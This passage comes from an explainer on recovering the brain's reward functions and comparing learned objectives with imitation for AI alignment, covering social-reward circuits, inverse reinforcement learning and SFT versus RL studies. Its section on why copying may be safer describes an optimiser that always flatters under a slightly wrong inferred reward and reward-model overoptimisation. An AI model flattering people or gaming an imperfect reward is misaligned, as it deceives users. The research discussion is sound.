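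### Sympathy and approval

Laughter depends on a person's own feelings, which the steering subsystem can monitor directly. But to care about a friend's pain, the subsystem needs some indication of what the friend feels. Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the brain briefly uses its predictors of its own feelings to infer someone else's.

Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts the cortex off from information about one's own body. The cortex's model of feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of the cortex's activity, which is about the other person. If Zoe looks miserable, the concept of misery becomes active, and a predictor that learned from one's own misery responds. The steering subsystem can treat this response as information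 about Zoe because the "thinking of another person" signal is on at the same time.

It then turns the information into a reward. Byrnes draws this as a circuit diagram, which amounts roughly to

reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance is a brief rise in arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose a friend (1) who matters a good deal (2) seems moderately unhappy (−3). Multiplying these values gives a reward of −6, so you have a motive to cheer her up. If an equally important enemy (−1) seems just as unhappy, the reward is +6.

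In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Approval Reward doesn't need an additional mechanism. When a friend turns and makes eye contact, your detectors respond strongly, and she is usually thinking about you at that moment. If she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with you. After many such moments, you come to want your friends' good opinion even when they are absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes also attributes pride and self-image to Approval Reward.

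Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to kindness. It gives you a motive to relieve a friend's suffering, but you can also escape the unpleasant feeling by looking away, deciding that she is fine or coming to see her as an enemy. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is one reason people don't do this all the time, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate. The circuit can also respond to a teddy bear because it has a face, and may fail to respond to slaves in someone who sees them as less than human.

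Byrnes has noticed that compassion and the desire for approval vary fairly independently between people, even though a single circuit for both rewards would seem to link them. He suggests that experience separates them. For example, someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly reacts to people in the background will collect many Approval Rewards and few Sympathy Rewards. This explanation can fit almost any pattern unless it is tested. Researchers could measure people's arousal in both situations, perhaps from their pupils, and check whether it predicts how compassionate and approval-seeking they are.

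Readers have found cases that the circuit doesn't easily explain. A commenter on *Social drives 1* points out that a close friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's, and that soldiers sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy. A single setting for friend or enemy would have to flip during each encounter. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argues that Approval Reward could sustain the enforcement of a norm but not start it. Once everyone despises people who wear the wrong clothes, joining in earns approval, but that doesn't explain why the first person cared. The reply suggests that such dynamics begin for non-social reasons and that social rewards take over later.

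Byrnes says he is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls his specific social circuits "oversimplified at best". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the preprint version, still presents the theory as a sketch.

### What neuroscientists have found so far

The evidence is strongest for the division into subsystems. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specialised circuits there and a more uniform learning system in the cortex. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and hormones, which would need specialised cells even if the regions did nothing to train the rest of the brain, so we can't tell from a count of cell types how many of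 them produce rewards.

For social drives, the best evidence comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. Mice that have been alone for a few days seek company and interact more than usual when they get it, much as thirsty mice drink more. In 2025, Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues identified one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active during isolation and another that is active when the mice are reunited. They also found that company doesn't satisfy the need without touch. So a fairly simple innate circuit can apparently support a social drive, and mice may have something like a set point for company.

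This supports Byrnes's claim that social drives have dedicated circuits in the steering subsystem. It isn't evidence for Sympathy Reward, since a lonely mouse may want company without caring how the other mouse feels. Byrnes expects loneliness to have a separate circuit. The same goes for a hypothalamic circuit, found by David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, that combines sexual drive with social contact to control mating.

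In one study, rats released others from restraints, but only if they were on friendly terms. Byrnes says this is consistent with his circuit, but offers a simpler explanation: rats may find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by muting the squeaks or playing recordings of them. If the helping depended entirely on the sound, we wouldn't need to suppose that rats read each other's feelings.

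Flies provide some support for the idea of many separate training signals. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to particular compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns about odours. Marblestone sees this as a possible ancient version of the Thought Assessors. It shows that a small brain can train several learning circuits in parallel. But the theory also requires each predictor in a mammal to learn from one particular innate reaction, which the fly data can't show. Marblestone also cites the songbird's dopamine system, which shows that a brain can reward a match with something it has learned, but not that it uses Byrnes's mechanism.

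Nobody has found the signal for "thinking of another person", or shown that a predictor of one's own distress is also used to recognize a friend's distress. Byrnes suggests starting with an innate face detector, tracing where its outputs go and studying those targets one by one. This could produce much better evidence than behaviour alone, because researchers could switch the neurons on and off and see what becomes rewarding. Marblestone expects the work to require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

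### How much does the genome specify?

Byrnes needs Thought Assessors because he thinks the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. If the genome placed some concepts there in advance, it could connect them to rewards directly.

The cortex has some innate organisation. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone reported that newborn macaques already have orderly maps of the visual field across their visual areas. That same year, they and other colleagues found that macaques raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective regions. The first result is compatible with Byrnes's theory, since a learning system can have innate large-scale wiring without innate concepts, and the second is what the theory would predict. Finding something like an innate concept of a person in the cortex would be stronger evidence against the theory.

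Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't build a circuit that directly detects thoughts about death, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. He put the chance that the genome has access to several mental events of this kind at about 3%. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows where or how the network will represent trees. The genome can, however, build a crude detector for cute faces by connecting a reward to the cells of the retina, because their positions are predictable.

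One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everybody. Turner replies that brain areas take on quite different functions in people born blind, yet blind people still care about others. A 2020 study by Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues weakens this reply. It found that the usual face-selective region responded when blind people felt models of faces. So at least one category has a fairly predictable location even without visual experience, though the genome may fix that location only indirectly, through the region's connections to other areas.

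Turner describes his argument as related to Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Thought Assessors would get around the obstacle by giving the genome indirect access to learned concepts. The genome provides a crude detector, the detector supplies examples, and the predictor uses them to find the relevant concept wherever it is. This access is only as accurate as the examples allow, which would explain why the boundaries of human sympathy are so imprecise.

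Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, which holds that values form as reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. A child who shares a toy and enjoys the game that follows becomes a little more inclined to share in similar situations. Many such inclinations, each tied to certain situations, eventually add up to the adult's values. On this view, we could not infer much about a person's values from a list of innate rewards, because those values depend heavily on which experiences came first.

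Byrnes also thinks that people learn their desires from rewards. But he argues that a learned desire fades unless rewards keep supporting it, so lasting social desires need social rewards. He thinks the wish for approval is innate because children have it very early, it seems to exist in every culture, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. He adds that he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. These points are reasonable but not decisive. Approval brings a small child food, comfort and attention from the start, so a child born without a wish for approval would have many chances to learn one.

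Genetic studies also don't settle whether genes specify values directly. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, but people's values could be heritable even if no gene specified them. A gene that made company slightly more rewarding could, after twenty years of learning, produce quite different friends, habits and opinions.

A sharper disagreement concerns empathy. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy doesn't need a special innate mechanism, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will naturally apply this to the similar idea of someone else's pain. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, partly because people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A small example shows what is at stake. Let a learner predict discomfort as

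w₁ × (someone is in pain) + w₂ × (it is me)

Suppose a learner predicts its own discomfort by adding two weights, one that applies when anyone has a toothache and one that applies only when the learner does. Its own toothache causes 10 units of discomfort, so if both weights start at zero, it first learns weights of 5 and 5. When a friend has a toothache, only the first weight applies, so the learner predicts a discomfort of 5, which looks like empathy. But the friend's toothache doesn't actually hurt the learner, so with more experience it learns weights of 0 and 10, and the empathy disappears.

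In Byrnes's circuit, the predictor stops learning whenever attention is on someone else's feelings, so the weights would stay at 5 and 5 and the empathy would last. Experimenters could test this by repeatedly exposing an animal to another's distress while nothing bad happens to the animal itself. If its response never faded, that would be hard to explain with Millidge's account. If Millidge is right, a search of the hypothalamus for the source of human kindness might find nothing, because the source would lie in how the cortex generalises.

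### Comparing species

Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits behind social behavior in related species with very different social lives. It should be easier to find how one drive differs between two similar brains than to reconstruct that drive from a single brain.

The classic case is a comparison of prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, with meadow voles, which mostly don't. The two species also differ in where their brains have receptors for vasopressin, a hormone that affects many social behaviours. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues added vasopressin receptors to part of the reward circuitry of male meadow voles, and the males then preferred a familiar partner. The species comparison had suggested that these receptors influence pair bonding, and the experiment confirmed that changing them could change the behaviour.

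Such comparisons can also mislead. Researchers had long thought that oxytocin, a related hormone, was essential for pair bonds in prairie voles. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the voles still formed pair bonds. Other systems may have compensated during development, or oxytocin may never have been essential. Two species differ in too many ways for a correlation between a receptor and a behaviour to identify a reward function. Comparisons are most useful for suggesting experiments like the one on meadow voles.

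In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed that human values consist of values shared with other mammals, combined with human cognition and thousands of years of cultural evolution. They drew on the work of Jaak Panksepp, who described seven basic emotional systems, including care, play, fear and rage.

This is attractive for the safety proposal because neuroscientists can study the shared part in animals, using experiments that would be impossible in people. But the shared part includes rage as well as care, so not all of it is worth copying. And if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, much of human morality depends on a drive that may be weak or absent in the animals that are easiest to study. He mentions that Arabian babblers, a type of bird, may have something similar, but he isn't sure whether rats have even the spiteful half of his proposed circuit.

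### Evolving a reward function

Researchers could also try to repeat evolution on a computer. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, 2009) describes a way to do this. The method starts with a measure of fitness, such as how much food an agent eats in its lifetime, and a range of environments. A computer then tries many reward functions. For each one, agents learn from that reward throughout their lives, and the computer records their average fitness. The best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness measure.

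In one of their experiments, agents lived in a small grid with two boxes. Fitness depended only on food, but the best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes. This increased fitness even when the boxes were empty for the first half of the agents' lives, because the agents opened them anyway, in what an observer might have called play, and already knew how when food appeared.

But the result depends on the simulated world. If the boxes had stayed empty, a reward for opening them would have wasted the agents' time. This problem is more serious for social rewards. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of food to help a neighbour, who returns a favour worth 3 units with probability p. The average gain from helping is 3p − 1. In a small group whose members meet every day, p might be 0.8, so helping gains the agent 1.4 units. Among strangers who rarely meet again, p might be 0.1, so helping loses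 0.7 units. A reward for helping would evolve in the first world but not in the second. To recover the human reward function this way, researchers would have to know how our ancestors lived, including how often they met strangers and how well they remembered favours, and much of this left no trace.

Even if a simulation matches our ancestors' environment, several reward functions might do equally well in it. Agents that enjoy their neighbours' relief will help, and so will agents that enjoy praise, as long as helpers get praised. If somebody is always watching, both kinds are equally fit, and we can't tell from the simulation which kind our ancestors resembled. Adding situations in which nobody is watching would separate them, but the programmer would then have to decide how common those situations were.

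Simulated evolution is probably more useful for testing a reward function than for discovering one. Researchers could give Byrnes's formula to simulated learners, vary how often they meet and whether they can see each other's reactions, and check whether sympathy and the wish for approval vary independently in the way he describes. If they didn't, his account would need a second circuit.

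## Do objectives transfer to new systems better than copied behaviour?

If researchers recovered one of the brain's rewards, such as the one that makes people want to relieve a friend's distress, they would need a reason to build it into a machine rather than train the machine on records of people being kind. Mineault and colleagues briefly cite others' argument that transferring an objective "can be less brittle" than copying behaviour and can generalise better. Much of the case for inferring the brain's loss functions depends on whether this is true.

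### Where the claim comes from

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), which Mineault and colleagues cite, argues that a reward function expresses an agent's preferences in a compact form that another agent can use. If the environment changes slightly, for instance because movements become noisier, the old policy may be useless, but the reward still applies. If the new environment contains unfamiliar situations, an engineer can extend the reward to cover them, but may have to discard the policy.

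*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ng and Russell presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning and did not test it. The point has been credited to Russell's earlier paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998).

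Arora and Doshi don't report an experiment that tests it either. They claim only that a reward remains a useful basis when the two agents or their environments differ mildly. A person and an AI differ much more than that. They add that learning a reward may generalise better than matching a policy, but the resulting agent may not fully reproduce the demonstrations. In one study they discuss, the learned policy and the expert's policy scored about equally well on the inferred reward, but the learned policy did worse on the true one. They conclude that the choice between learning a reward and matching a policy needs more thorough analysis.

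Arora and Doshi's survey is out of date on one point. They wrote that existing methods couldn't handle more than a few dozen states, but the Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe has 360 million parameters. But the survey covers only reward functions, while the sentence in Mineault and colleagues is about loss functions in general, so the survey doesn't support the idea that, say, the visual cortex's loss would transfer well.

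*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also says that inferring rewards helps when the environment or the task changes. But it adds that a system trained by imitation can generalise to unseen situations that resemble the demonstrations, and usually trains much faster than one that learns by trial and error.

Economists make a similar argument for inferring preferences. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so past behaviour doesn't directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated what Danes want from cars and simulated other tax rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most people better off, raised more revenue and reduced pollution. A model that only summarised past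 purchases could not have made this prediction. But the prediction is correct only if the estimated preferences are, and Rawat and Rust mention no actual tax change that tested it.

### When small mistakes add up

Behavioural cloning treats a demonstration as labelled examples and trains a learner to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. The best-known objection is that the clone's mistakes take it into situations that no demonstration covers.

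Suppose that a clone learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. At each step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting to the edge. No recording shows how to get back, so assume that it never does, and that each step away from the middle costs 1. The chance that it has drifted by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, so the expected cost of a drive of T steps is

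(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999ᵀ)

This comes to 0.055 for 10 steps and 4.9 for 100, so a drive ten times as long has a total about 90 times as large. If the clone could always return to the middle at the next step, the totals would be only 0.01 and 0.1.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version in 2010. If a clone errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, and each step can cost at most 1, then over T steps

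clone's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

An agent that learns from reward can avoid the problem by practising. It drifts to the edge, gets less reward there and learns to steer back. A clone can practise too, using a method that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011. They let the clone drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. When mistakes are easy to recover from, the extra error grows only in proportion to T. The method needs an expert who is available to answer questions, but not a reward function.

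Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that ordinary cloning can also do better than the T² formula suggests. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in at least 1% of drives has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, chance of passing this test. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such policy passes is below 5%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the chosen policy departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of drives, in which case its expected extra loss is at most 0.01 × T.

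The calculation doesn't depend on the length of a drive, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². Ross and Bagnell's formula, T²ε, still holds, but ε is the error rate per step, and it falls as demonstrations get longer because they contain more steps to learn from. If the clone departs from the expert in 1% of 100-step drives, ε is about 0.0001 and T²ε is 1, the same as 0.01 × T.

Foster and colleagues' result requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy and that uses one policy throughout the task, instead of learning a separate one for each step. It also requires a suitable loss, and their analysis uses the logarithmic loss that engineers use to train language models. The conditions are less favourable for robots. In 2025, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, a smooth,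 deterministic clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and the controlled system is stable.

Compounding errors can be reduced without a reward function, so they are a weaker argument for copying objectives than they first appear. All these results also assume that the clone operates in the demonstrator's environment, whereas the claim about transfer mainly concerns what happens when the environment changes.

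### A wall in the corridor

The corridor from the section on behaviour provides a simple test. An animal presses right twice to move from A through B to C, where the trial ends. The original reward is 1 for entering C, the shaped reward is 0.9 for moving from A to B, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Now suppose a wall blocks the way from A to B, and pressing up at A, which used to do nothing, leads straight to C. A clone has learned to press right at A, so it presses right forever.

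What an agent with a reward function does depends on how the engineer stored the reward. One option is a table with a number for each place and button. Under the shaped reward, the entry for pressing right at A is 0.9, because that press used to lead to B. The entry for pressing up is 0. The table still contains these numbers after the wall goes up, so the agent can collect 0.9 at every step by walking into the wall:

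0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

This is the most reward it can get, so it behaves just like the clone. The original reward also fails in this form, because its only nonzero entry is 1 for pressing right at B, which the agent can no longer reach.

| How the engineer stored the reward | Total for pressing right at A forever | Total for pressing up at A |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward, by place and button | 9 | 0 |
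| Original reward, by place and button | 0 | 0 |
| Original reward, for entering C | 0 | 1 |

Only the agent with a reward for entering C has a reason to press up. The tables fail because they reward an action that used to have a good result, instead of rewarding the result. Shaping doesn't cause the failure, because the shaped reward also works if the engineer recalculates it from where the agent actually ends up. Staying at A then gives 0 and going from A to C gives 1.

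This is a danger for inferred rewards, because many methods produce such a table. Innate rewards may transfer better. A reward for water in the mouth depends on an outcome, so it should still work if a different button delivers the water, provided the new system can detect the outcome.

An agent with the right reward still has to learn that pressing up leads to C, either by trying the button or from an accurate map, and trying things in the real world can be slow or risky. A clone would need only one new demonstration. It might need none if the original demonstrations had included other blocked corridors and it had learned to try a different button when one stopped working.

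### Moving a learned reward

In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine tested whether an agent could learn a transferable reward from demonstrations. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two networks together. One of them, the discriminator, tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. The learner is rewarded for making its steps look like the demonstrator's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

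eᶠ / (eᶠ + π)

where π is the probability that the learner would take that action in that state, and f is a number that the discriminator learns. If π is 0.2 and eᶠ is 0.6, the estimate is 75%. Once the learner has become a good copy of the demonstrator, f contains information about the reward, but possibly in a shaped form. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into parts:

f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

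The last two terms have the same form as reward shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. To train a new agent in a new environment, the researchers kept g and discarded h. They proved that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and the environment's states are suitably connected.

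They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to get around a wall to a goal, and after training the researchers moved the gap to the other side. In the other, a four-legged robot had learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. For comparison, they took a policy trained by imitation in the original environment and ran it unchanged in the new one. Higher scores are better:

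| | Changed maze | Changed body |
|---|---|---|
| New agent, learned reward for states | −8.8 | 130 |
| New agent, learned reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41 |
| Imitation policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −59 |
| New agent, true reward | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, the learned reward that depended only on states did almost as well as the true reward. With the damaged robot, it did less than half as well as the true reward, but still far better than imitation. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, its advantage over imitation disappeared in the maze and nearly disappeared with the robot, much as in the corridor.

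The comparison gave agents with a reward function an advantage, because they could practise in the new environment while the imitation policy had to work there immediately. This may fairly reflect how engineers would use the two methods, since a fixed policy provides no measure of success to practise with. Still, the extra practice explains some of the difference. In the original environments, imitation and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning did about equally well.

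The demonstrations also came from programs trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, so the demonstrators were maximising something simple. Human behaviour is harder to explain with a simple objective.

### What has to be true of the demonstrations

Watching a learner in two environments can reveal its reward, as described in the section on behaviour. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour showed that the usual conditions for this are not enough when researchers have a limited number of demonstrations instead of the complete policy. In that case, the two environments also have to differ by a large enough amount.

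A pair of equations shows why. Suppose one environment implies x + y = 2 for two unknown rewards, and a very similar one implies x + 1.01y = 2.01. The solution is x = 1 and y = 1, but a sampling error that changes 2.01 to 2.02 changes the solution to x = 0 and y = 2. If the second environment is less similar and implies x − y = 0 instead, the same error of 0.01 changes the solution only to x = 1.005 and y = 0.995.

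Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any environment with the same states and actions. With one expert, they could guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original. These results make Arora and Doshi's reference to mild differences more precise. They also suggest that researchers who want to copy a human reward should study people in very different circumstances, which is easier to do for rewards from food than for rewards from friendship.

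These guarantees depend on a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that researchers typically assume an agent follows a fixed policy computed from a reward function. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when this kind of assumption is wrong. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, under a common model of noisy choice, misjudging the amount of noise only rescales the inferred reward. But in papers from 2023 and 2024, they found that even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the environment can produce a reward that ranks policies wrongly. They also found that small errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to large errors in the reward.

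Moving an inferred reward to a different planner can expose such a mistake, even if the researcher's model fitted the animal's choices perfectly. The mouse described earlier passed up nearby food for water four steps away, but not for water five steps away. Suppose that its true discount factor is 0.8 and that food is worth 0.45 times as much to it as water. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain both choices by giving food a value of 0.7. Now an engineer gives this reward to a machine with a discount factor of 0.9 and puts the water six steps away. The water is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which is less than 0.7, so the machine goes for the food. With the mouse's true food value of 0.45, it would have gone for the water.

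Poor demonstrations can do similar damage. Arora and Doshi describe an example in which a person drew routes across rough terrain for a robot. One route took a wide detour over grass for no reason the robot's map could represent. To make this route look optimal, the algorithm lowered the penalty for crossing grass everywhere, which changed the robot's other routes. A clone would also have copied the bad route, but the inferred reward spread the mistake to places the person never drew on. A method that gave long detours less influence fixed this problem.

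Errors in a reward function carry over to new situations along with the parts that are correct. This could happen with an inferred social reward. If people were afraid to confront a bully and researchers mistook their reluctance for indifference to the victim, a machine given the inferred reward might be indifferent to victims even when it had nothing to fear.

### Evidence from language models

Language models have provided a larger test of learning by copying against learning from reward. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train a model further on example answers, which is essentially behavioural cloning for text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

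Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model had to navigate city streets, using directions like "north" in training and "left" in the test.

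Under the changed card rule, supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning apparently learned to apply the old rules regardless of the instructions, like the clone that keeps pressing right.

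However, reinforcement learning depended on some imitation, because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to learn from reward until the researchers had given it supervised fine-tuning. In the maze experiment, Fu and colleagues moved a reward to a new environment and trained an agent there. Chu and colleagues instead trained a model on a reward and then tested it under new rules without further training. Their experiment provides evidence that learning from reward can produce a more general policy, but it doesn't test whether the reward itself transfers.

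Later work found that the choice of examples explains much of the difference. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues used the same card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They pointed out that the usual training examples all contain the same instructions, so a model can do well without reading the instructions. When they varied the instructions, supervised fine-tuning generalised well to new ones. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples also improved the models' performance on harder puzzles, and combining varied instructions with reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about economics, where models that don't infer preferences can predict the effects of some policies if past policies varied enough.

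The length of supervised fine-tuning also affects the comparison. Hangzhan Jin and colleagues reported in 2025 that performance on unfamiliar problems rose early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, and that the reinforcement learning that followed mostly restored what had been lost. Comparing reinforcement learning with a model that has had too much supervised fine-tuning therefore overstates how much new ability reinforcement learning adds.

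### Forgetting less

Copying can also damage abilities that a model already has. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, compared copying with reinforcement learning. Among models trained to the same level on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

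One of their experiments used a small network that classified handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network initially answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 2 with 30% and 7 with 10%. Reinforcement learning only has to remove the 7, which would leave 4 with about 67% and 2 with about 33%. But if the labelled examples use 0 for every even digit, supervised fine-tuning makes the network answer 0, which it never did before for this picture. Both methods produce networks with perfect scores, but supervised fine-tuning changes the network far more.

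The researchers then made correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage seems to come from staying close to the original policy, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

Howard Chen and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They attributed the reduced forgetting mainly to the model training on its own outputs, and found that even outputs that are only roughly up to date help. In early 2026, Shenfeld and other colleagues applied the idea to learning from demonstrations. A copy of the model is given a demonstration and acts as a teacher. The model itself attempts the task without the demonstration and learns from the teacher's assessment of its attempt. This method produced better results on new tasks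 and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, without a reward function.

These results resemble the earlier ones on driving, where Ross and colleagues also improved a clone by training it in situations it had reached itself. In both cases, some of the benefit that people might attribute to having an objective comes from practice.

The rewards in these experiments were also unusually good. A program could check, for example, whether four cards made 24, so nobody had to infer the reward from behaviour, dopamine or the hypothalamus. The language-model studies therefore provide some evidence that training on a correct, checkable objective can generalise better than careless copying. They don't test approximate objectives, and an objective inferred from a brain would be approximate.

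### Why copying may be safer

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator isn't generally meant to outperform its expert. This is a disadvantage for an engineer who wants the best possible helicopter pilot, but it can be an advantage for safety. An accurate imitator of humans will do roughly what humans do, and humans rarely do anything unprecedented. An optimiser searches for the highest-scoring action, and if its objective is slightly wrong, that action may be one that no human would take.

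Suppose people answer honestly 90% of the time and flatter 10% of the time. Suppose also that researchers infer a reward of 1 for honesty and 1.1 for flattery, when the correct values are 1.1 for honesty and 1 for flattery. A model that accurately copies people's behaviour will flatter 10% of the time, but an agent that maximises the inferred reward will always flatter, even though each reward was off by only 0.1.

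Engineers can choose something in between by penalising the agent for moving away from human behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, measured by KL divergence, the best policy is

probability of an answer ∝ human probability × e^(reward / β)

With β = 1, the agent flatters 11% of the time, hardly more than people do. This rises to 23% with β = 0.1 and over 99.9% with β = 0.01. Engineers often train language models with a similar penalty, usually for moving away from a model that has already learned from human examples. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 why such a penalty might be needed. As they optimised language models harder against an imperfect reward model, the score from a better one, which stood in for human judgement, first rose and then fell.

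Jessica Taylor proposed a related compromise in 2016, which she called a quantilizer. It uses the inferred reward to rank the actions a human might take, then picks at random from the top fraction, weighted by how likely a human would be to take each one. If it uses the top 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it would be for a human. So if humans choose a disastrous action once in a million times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 times, even if the inferred reward ranks it highest, whereas a maximiser might choose it every time. The guarantee weakens with repetition, because 10,000 independent choices at that rate would give a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

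All of this assumes that the imitation is accurate. The driving clone ended up at the edge of the road because its small errors had led it into situations the driver hadn't demonstrated. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda addressed this problem with an idealised imitator that gets help from the demonstrator when its plausible models of the demonstrator predict different actions. They proved that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator is in control remain unlikely when the imitator is. Their imitator considers an enormous range of models, so nobody could run it as described, but the idea of getting help when uncertain is more practical.

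An imitator also copies unwanted behaviour, such as lying, angry outbursts and exploitation. Mineault and colleagues hope to leave such tendencies out by editing the reward function. Engineers can also edit demonstrations, for instance by removing examples of cruelty. They don't need to understand where cruelty comes from in the brain to do this, but they can remove only the kinds they recognise.

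Copying human behaviour gives an AI the least guidance in situations no human has faced, such as running a thousand copies of itself at once or reading every message in a large company. An accurate reward for other people's welfare would be most valuable in those situations. But they are also the furthest from the ones in which researchers could have measured the reward, so an error in it would be hardest to notice there.

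## What happened when brain-inspired objectives were put into artificial systems?

No published study appears to have inferred a reward function from neural recordings, installed it in an artificial agent and measured whether the agent became safer. Researchers have tried parts of this plan by giving agents drives that fade once the agent has enough, rewards that depend on how other agents are doing, and visual layers modelled on a monkey's visual system. Most of these experiments took only an idea or a formula from biology. The vision work used brain recordings much more, but it didn't transfer objectives.

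### Several needs in one agent

The homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for bringing its internal levels closer to their set points, comes from a theory of animal behaviour. In experiments with artificial agents, researchers choose the set points and the exact formula themselves rather than measuring them in an animal.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used this reward to compare two ways of handling several needs. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in its own corner. It had four internal levels, which fell slowly and rose when the agent stood on the matching resource. Each level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5.

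One version of the agent used a single deep Q-network (DQN), a standard system that learns to estimate the value of each action. Its reward was how much it reduced a single drive that combined all four needs. The modular version had a smaller network for each need, and each network's reward depended only on that need. The modular agent added the four networks' estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

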